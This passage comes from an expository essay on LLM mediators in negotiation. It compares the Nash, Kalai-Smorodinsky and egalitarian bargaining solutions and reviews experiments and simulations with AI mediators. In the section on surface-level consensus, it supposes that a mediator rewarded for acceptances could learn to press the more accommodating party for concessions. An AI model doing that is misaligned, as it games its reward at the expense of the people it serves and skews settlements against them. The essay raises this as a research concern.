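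The study suggests that a developer can test a mediator by swapping the buyer's and seller's preferences and alternatives. Under any symmetric rule, their gains should also swap exactly. Changing which role the prompt names first won't reveal much, because that order had only a small effect in the study.

The mediator should also draw its explanation from the calculation, giving the rule, the utilities it inferred and the value it assigned to going to court, so that a party can correct a mistake before voting on the deal. Ana can check her own figures this way, but she can't see Ben's without his consent. Because Ben's figures are private, the Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions have a small practical advantage. The mediator can tell both partners that each gets 64% of what they could have gained (Kalai-Smorodinsky) or that each gains 43.3 points (egalitarian), which reveals less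 than a full list of Ben's preferences. To show Ana that (70, 60) has the largest product of gains, it would have to tell her how much Ben gains from that deal and from the alternatives.

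## What experiments with language-model mediators have shown

No published experiment seems to have given LLM mediators different bargaining solutions to aim for and compared the settlements that two parties reached. Researchers have mostly compared an LLM with a human mediator or with no mediator. Their results help show whether an LLM can calm people down, find trades and draft terms that both sides accept. But every way of scoring a settlement favours some divisions over others, even when nobody chose it for that reason.

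### Calmer disputes, but not clearly more settlements

Hale and Gratch put an LLM mediator into live disputes about a basketball jersey. The buyer ordered it for a sick nephew and believes the seller sent the wrong one. The seller thinks the buyer misread the listing, and each has posted a bad review of the other. GPT-4o played the buyer, and 164 people played the seller. After eight messages, either side could propose a final deal or walk away.

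Some disputes had no mediator, some had an untrained person from a crowdsourcing site, and some had an AI mediator. For the AI mediator, GPT-5 mini followed the conversation and rated from one to ten how much it needed a mediator to step in. When the rating was above seven, the larger GPT-5 wrote a message. The human and AI mediators could see how many points each party had given each issue.

| Mediator | Disputes | Ended in a walk-away |
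|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47% |
| None | 59 | 54% |
| Untrained human | 50 | 58% |

Disputes with the AI mediator ended in a walk-away least often, but differences this large could easily arise by chance (p = .53). A study would need about 800 disputes in each group to have a good chance of detecting a real seven-percentage-point reduction in walk-aways.

The effect on emotions was clearer. GPT-4.1 rated the emotions in the sellers' messages on a scale from 0 to 1. After the AI mediator stepped in, average negative emotion fell from 0.24 to 0.18 and average positive emotion rose from 0.09 to 0.14. Neither changed significantly after a human mediator's messages. To see whether emotions would have changed without mediation, Hale and Gratch also checked the unmediated disputes at the points where the AI would have stepped in, and found no significant change. However, GPT-4.1's ratings matched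 human judgments moderately well for anger (a correlation of 0.58) and hardly at all for fear (0.03) or sadness (0.10), which also count as negative emotions. The ratings would also look the same whether a seller calmed down because the mediator found a good trade or because the seller gave up on a fair claim.

The AI suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to step in, compared with 7% for the human mediators. The human mediators were often vague, for example telling both sides that they would have to compromise. The AI proposed whole packages. In one, the buyer would apologise, and the seller would remove or update the bad review and give a 20% store credit. The mediator's instructions give no reason for the 20%, so this figure is as arbitrary as the $275,000 that ChatGPT suggested in the lease dispute.

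### What joint points reward

Hale and Gratch also compared the two sides' combined scores. In disputes where the sides' priorities differed most, and trades could therefore create the most value, combined scores tended to be higher with the AI mediator than with human mediators, but the difference just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = .056). The comparison left out disputes with no mediator, so it can't show that an AI mediator creates more value than none. Because walking away scored zero, a higher average could come from more deals, better deals or both.

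A total can also hide large differences in who benefits. The buyer's points were always 57 for a refund, 16 for getting the seller's review removed, 14 for keeping the buyer's own review up and 13 for an apology. The average seller gave 38.9 points to avoiding a refund, 30.3 to getting the buyer's review removed, 15.7 to keeping the seller's own review up and 15.1 to an apology. Suppose the buyer removes the bad review and both sides apologise, which costs neither of them any points. The remaining terms then give these scores:

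| Refund | Seller's review | Buyer | Seller | Total | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Removed | 86 | 45.4 | 131.4 | 3,904 |
| Full | Stays up | 70 | 61.1 | 131.1 | 4,277 |
| Partial | Removed | 57.5 | 64.9 | 122.4 | 3,729 |
| Partial | Stays up | 41.5 | 80.6 | 122.1 | 3,343 |

A mediator that maximises the parties' total points would have the seller remove the review, because the buyer values removal 0.3 points more than the seller values keeping it. The seller would lose 15.7 points for that small gain in the total. If walking away is worth zero points to each side, the Nash solution keeps the review up.

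Valuing no deal at zero fits the payments in the experiment, since nobody earned a bonus after a walk-away. Within the story, however, a seller who walks away keeps the buyer's money and leaves the seller's review up, which is worth 54.6 points to the seller on the same scale. The buyer's review also stays up, which is worth 14 points to the buyer. If these values are used for no deal, the Nash solution gives the buyer only a partial refund and lets the seller's review stay up. A mediator in this dispute would therefore have to decide how to value no deal before it could apply the Nash solution.

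The points may not last, either. The correlation between participants' priorities before and after the dispute was 0.58, which is low enough to allow large changes. With four issues, the correlation is 0.6 if someone swaps their first and second priorities and also their third and fourth. If Ana made a similar change, she would want the software more than the contracts, and a mediator using her old form would give her the wrong asset. Some participants may have answered carelessly, or decided afterwards that they had never cared much about what they lost. But some may have changed their minds during the dispute, so a mediator should ask again shortly before it drafts a proposal.

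### Improving a deal that the parties have already made

Howard Raiffa suggested in 1985 that a neutral third party could also help after the two sides have reached a deal. In a "post-settlement settlement", the third party talks to each side privately, looks for improvements and proposes a replacement. The original deal stands unless both sides accept the new one.

Yang and Nyarko explain why people might be more open at this stage. A buyer who urgently needs a web domain for a product launch will hide the deadline while the price is open, because the seller could hold out for more. Once they have agreed on a price, the buyer can safely mention the deadline, and the seller can admit to wanting a quick sale. Yang and Nyarko cite an auction experiment by Sander Onderstal and Yang Yang in which suppliers knew which project location the buyer liked best. Before the auction, when recommending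 that location could drive down the price, 42% of bidders did so, compared with 94% of winning suppliers afterwards.

This reasoning works best if the mediator does not change the price. If it raised the price for buyers in a hurry, buyers would have a reason to hide their deadlines again.

Yang and Nyarko tested the idea with 344 people, who negotiated in pairs over a domain that a geography teacher had bought by mistake. In half of the experiment, the pairs simply kept the deals they made. In the other half, GPT-4.1 interviewed each side for three minutes. It could see the deal and the chat, but not either person's private instructions. A second GPT-4.1 agent then used both interviews to draft a replacement. Participants rated five statements from 1 to 7:

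| Statement | No LLM | With LLM |
|---|---|---|
| I am satisfied with the agreement | 4.90 | 5.64 |
| It feels fair to both sides | 4.84 | 5.55 |
| I am satisfied with the process | 5.20 | 5.84 |
| The other side is satisfied | 5.64 | 5.99 |
| It is clear and easy to implement | 6.17 | 6.21 |

The first four differences are statistically significant. The 0.74-point rise in satisfaction is a difference between two groups, not a change in the same people over time. Part of it may come from the attention people got in the interview, or from reading that the AI would look for "win-win improvements", since the comparison group had neither. Yang and Nyarko acknowledge both possibilities.

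Only ten of the 75 pairs turned the replacement down, and in nine of those one side had accepted it. This is good evidence that people liked the drafts, but the researchers had no scores to show whether each draft was better for both sides.

Earlier software for post-settlement settlements had much lower success rates, though the rates aren't directly comparable because the older studies counted improvements and Yang and Nyarko counted acceptances. Yang and Nyarko describe a 1997 study in which 14 pairs with inefficient deals reached this stage, and only three improved their deals. In a 2016 study, 21 of 163 such pairs did. Those systems relied on preferences that people had stated before negotiating, and required people to bargain again to improve their deals. An LLM can collect their current preferences and draft the new terms itself.

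The drafts lowered the price in two pairs and left it unchanged in the rest, although an adjustment came up in 27 of 152 interviews and 13 of those people wanted one. A draft can also change the division of money without changing the price. In 65 pairs the drafts set terms for the transfer and its fees, and a draft that keeps a price of $2,500 but makes the seller pay a $100 fee moves $100 to the buyer. Yang and Nyarko don't report which side such terms favoured overall.

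Post-settlement settlement turns the first deal into a new disagreement point, but the parties still need a bargaining rule to divide the improvement. Suppose Ana and Ben first agree to halve both assets, which gives each of them 50 points. The Nash solution would then raise Ana to 68.8 points and Ben to 60.7. If Ben had bargained harder and left Ana only 40% of each asset, they would have started from 40 points for Ana and 60 for Ben, and the Nash solution would have raised them to 55 and 68.6. Both would still gain, but Ana would end up almost 14 points worse off than if she had held out for half. Ben would therefore have a reason to bargain hard in the first round, even if he knew a mediator would step in later.

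### Messages that people like

In other studies, LLMs wrote mediators' messages for disputes that the messages could not affect. *Robots in the Middle* (Tan, Westermann and colleagues, 2024), an early example, compared GPT-4o with people who had no mediation experience, using 50 short disputes written for the study. Evaluators, who were also not mediators, judged the results without knowing who had produced them. They rated GPT-4o's choice of approach equal to or better than the humans' in 62% of cases, and its messages in 84%.

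The evaluators tended to mark people down for proposing very specific solutions or saying who was at fault. That standard may suit mediators who only help people talk, but it is a poor test of one that drafts terms. In one dispute, a person wanted someone to delete a picture of them from social media. The human message told the other person to delete it, saying that keeping it up without consent was illegal. The evaluator preferred GPT-4o's message, which suggested posting a different picture that both would find funny. If the first person did have a legal right to get the picture deleted, GPT-4o should not have treated that right as something to bargain over, even in a friendlier message.

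In *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, Hale, Kim and colleagues found a similar preference. They showed 106 people a message from an LLM and one from an untrained human mediator, and 71 thought the LLM's message would be more effective. In a second study, human mediators took part in 98 live disputes, and the researchers later asked GPT-4o when it would have stepped in. In the half of disputes where the human's timing was closer to GPT-4o's, 11% ended with someone walking away, compared with 29% in the other half.

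This doesn't show that GPT-4o would have done better in the mediator's place. When a dispute is going well, both a person and a model may stay silent, which counts as perfect agreement about timing. For disputes where the human stepped in, Hale and colleagues also compared the human's and the model's reasons for doing so. Closer agreement predicted fewer walk-aways, but the mediators in these disputes were still human.

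Highly rated messages may not lead to agreement. In *ProMediate*, Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025) simulated multi-party negotiations with LLMs in every role. They found almost no correlation (0.01) between the quality of a mediator's message and whether the parties moved closer together afterwards. They suggest that a good message can expose a hidden disagreement, so consensus may fall before it rises.

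Bergen and Kraus had an AI interview students before a dispute with fictional roommates and measured how prepared the students felt. The students never negotiated, so the study can't show whether better preparation would have changed the settlement.

### Agreement from people who give way

Simulations let researchers run many more disputes than they could with people. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, used 330 real civil disputes from a database of China's Supreme People's Court to generate more than 14,000 simulated mediations. They told the LLM parties to behave in particular ways, such as competing or putting the other side's interests first. The table shows what happened when all the parties in a dispute behaved the same way, with consensus and satisfaction scored out of 100:

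| Behaviour | All parties accepted | Consensus | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborating | 99% | 76.3 | 61.1 |
| Compromising | 99% | 75.3 | 58.7 |
| Accommodating | 97% | 75.5 | 53.4 |
| Avoiding | 37% | 60.8 | 44.7 |
| Competing | 11% | 33.0 | 35.0 |

Accommodating parties reached about as much consensus as compromising ones but were less satisfied. Chen and colleagues call this "surface-level consensus", in which people agree outwardly while giving up things they wanted. The gap is only about five points, and the satisfaction scores are the least reliable part of the study. The LLM that judged satisfaction agreed only weakly with legal experts, who also agreed only weakly with each other.

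The warning is plausible anyway, and it matters if developers reward a mediator for reaching agreements. If Ana is accommodating, she may accept 35 points while Ben gets 80, because she expects only 30 from court. This would raise the acceptance rate as much as if she had got 70. A mediator trained on acceptances could learn to ask for more concessions from whoever is more willing to make them.

Liu and colleagues' simulations suggest that a mediator can also get in the way. They compared a basic LLM mediator with one that looked for emotional and communication problems before it spoke. The table gives the average rise in consensus, in percentage points:

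| How the parties behaved | No mediator | Basic mediator | Socially aware mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 18.7 | 20.1 | 22.6 |
| Avoiding difficult topics | 17.5 | 14.3 | 13.3 |
| Competing | 6.8 | 7.0 | 10.7 |

The socially aware mediator raised consensus scores by almost four points over no mediator, both for accommodating parties and for competing ones, but parties who avoided difficult topics reached more consensus without it. Each figure comes from 30 conversations. GPT-4.1 scored consensus on five criteria, including shared goals and a cooperative tone. Only one criterion was agreement on terms, and a lopsided deal would score as high on it as a balanced one.

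### Why these results can't rank the rules

*Who Should Know What?* tests the closest thing to an LLM mediator with an explicit bargaining target, a mediator told to maximise the LLM traders' total gains. The paper reports how close the mediator came to the maximum, but not how its trades divided the gains among the traders.

One of the simplest markets of this kind shows why the division matters. Trader A has two units of X and one of Y, while trader B has one of X and two of Y. A values each unit of X at 5 and each unit of Y at 95, while B values them at 55 and 45.

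| What A gives | What B gives | A's gain | B's gain | Total | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two X | Two Y | 180 | 20 | 200 | 3,600 |
| Two X | One Y | 85 | 65 | 150 | 5,525 |

A mediator that followed its instructions perfectly would propose the first trade, which gives A nine-tenths of the gains. If only whole units can be traded, the Nash solution is the second trade, which produces only three-quarters of the largest total gain. A mediator that used the Nash solution would therefore score worse on the researchers' measure.

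The Nash solution gives Ana and Ben the highest joint total, at 130 points, compared with 128.3 for Kalai-Smorodinsky and 126.7 for the egalitarian solution. But if Ana's points added up to 300, the same three deals would total 270, 271.7 and 273.3, reversing the ranking. Joint totals can't rank efficient deals unless the partners' points are comparable, though they can show that halving both assets is wasteful, because both partners do better under all three solutions.

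Acceptance is more useful, since a mediator can't settle anything without it. However, all four rules give Ana and Ben more than they expect from court, so the partners might accept any of them. Agreement can even become more common as the division gets worse. In another experiment in *Who Should Know What?*, a buyer and a seller bargained without a mediator, and the researchers scored each price as

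4(v − p)(p − c)/(v − c)²,

where p is the price, v is the buyer's value and c is the seller's cost. An even split scores 1, and a deal that gives one side everything scores 0. When agents running on Grok 4.7 learned each other's exact values, they reached agreement in every negotiation, up from 80% when they knew only whether a beneficial deal existed. But the average score of their agreements fell from 0.89 to 0.17, about what a 96–4 split would score.

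This score does depend on the division, but it is the Nash product on a different scale, so it would favour the Nash solution by definition, just as a count of equal gains would favour the egalitarian solution. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) also uses the product to measure how fairly LLM negotiators divide a surplus. The model that reached efficient deals most often, a Claude model, did so in only 21.2% of cases, and only 8.5% were also reasonably balanced. These results are a good reason to measure the division separately from efficiency, but they don't show which division a mediator should aim for.

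Satisfaction scores have a different weakness, because people judge a deal partly by what they expected and how the process felt. A buyer can be happier with a higher price if the seller started even higher, as happened in some GPT-4o negotiations in the previous anchoring studies. Averaging the two parties' scores can also hide that one is delighted and the other unhappy.

Yang and Nyarko describe the Habermas Machine, an LLM system that helps larger groups agree by collecting members' opinions and drafting statements they can all support. People preferred its drafts to a human mediator's, but drafting a shared statement is a different task from dividing assets between two parties with different outside options, so research on group agreement doesn't fill the gap.

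To compare the rules directly, researchers could assign each participant cash values for the issues and so know what every deal is worth to each side. They could then pick the mediator's rule at random for each pair and measure each side's gains, how often both sides accept, and how much people misreport once they know the rule. Ana and Ben's original dispute would be a poor test because the three classic solutions give similar deals. The version in which court is worth 50 points to Ana would be better, since Ben gets 55, 46.5 or 40 points depending on the rule. If 87% of pairs accepted under one rule and 80% under another, the researchers would need about 440 pairs per rule to have a good chance of detecting the difference. That is almost six times the number of pairs that accepted or rejected a draft in Yang and Nyarko's study.

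Dinc, Kesten and Ozyurt (2026) are comparing an algorithmic mediation procedure with free bargaining in *An experiment on algorithmic mediation*, a registered study due to end in March 2027. They are also varying whether people know each other's gender, to find out whether the algorithm narrows or widens the gap between men's and women's results.
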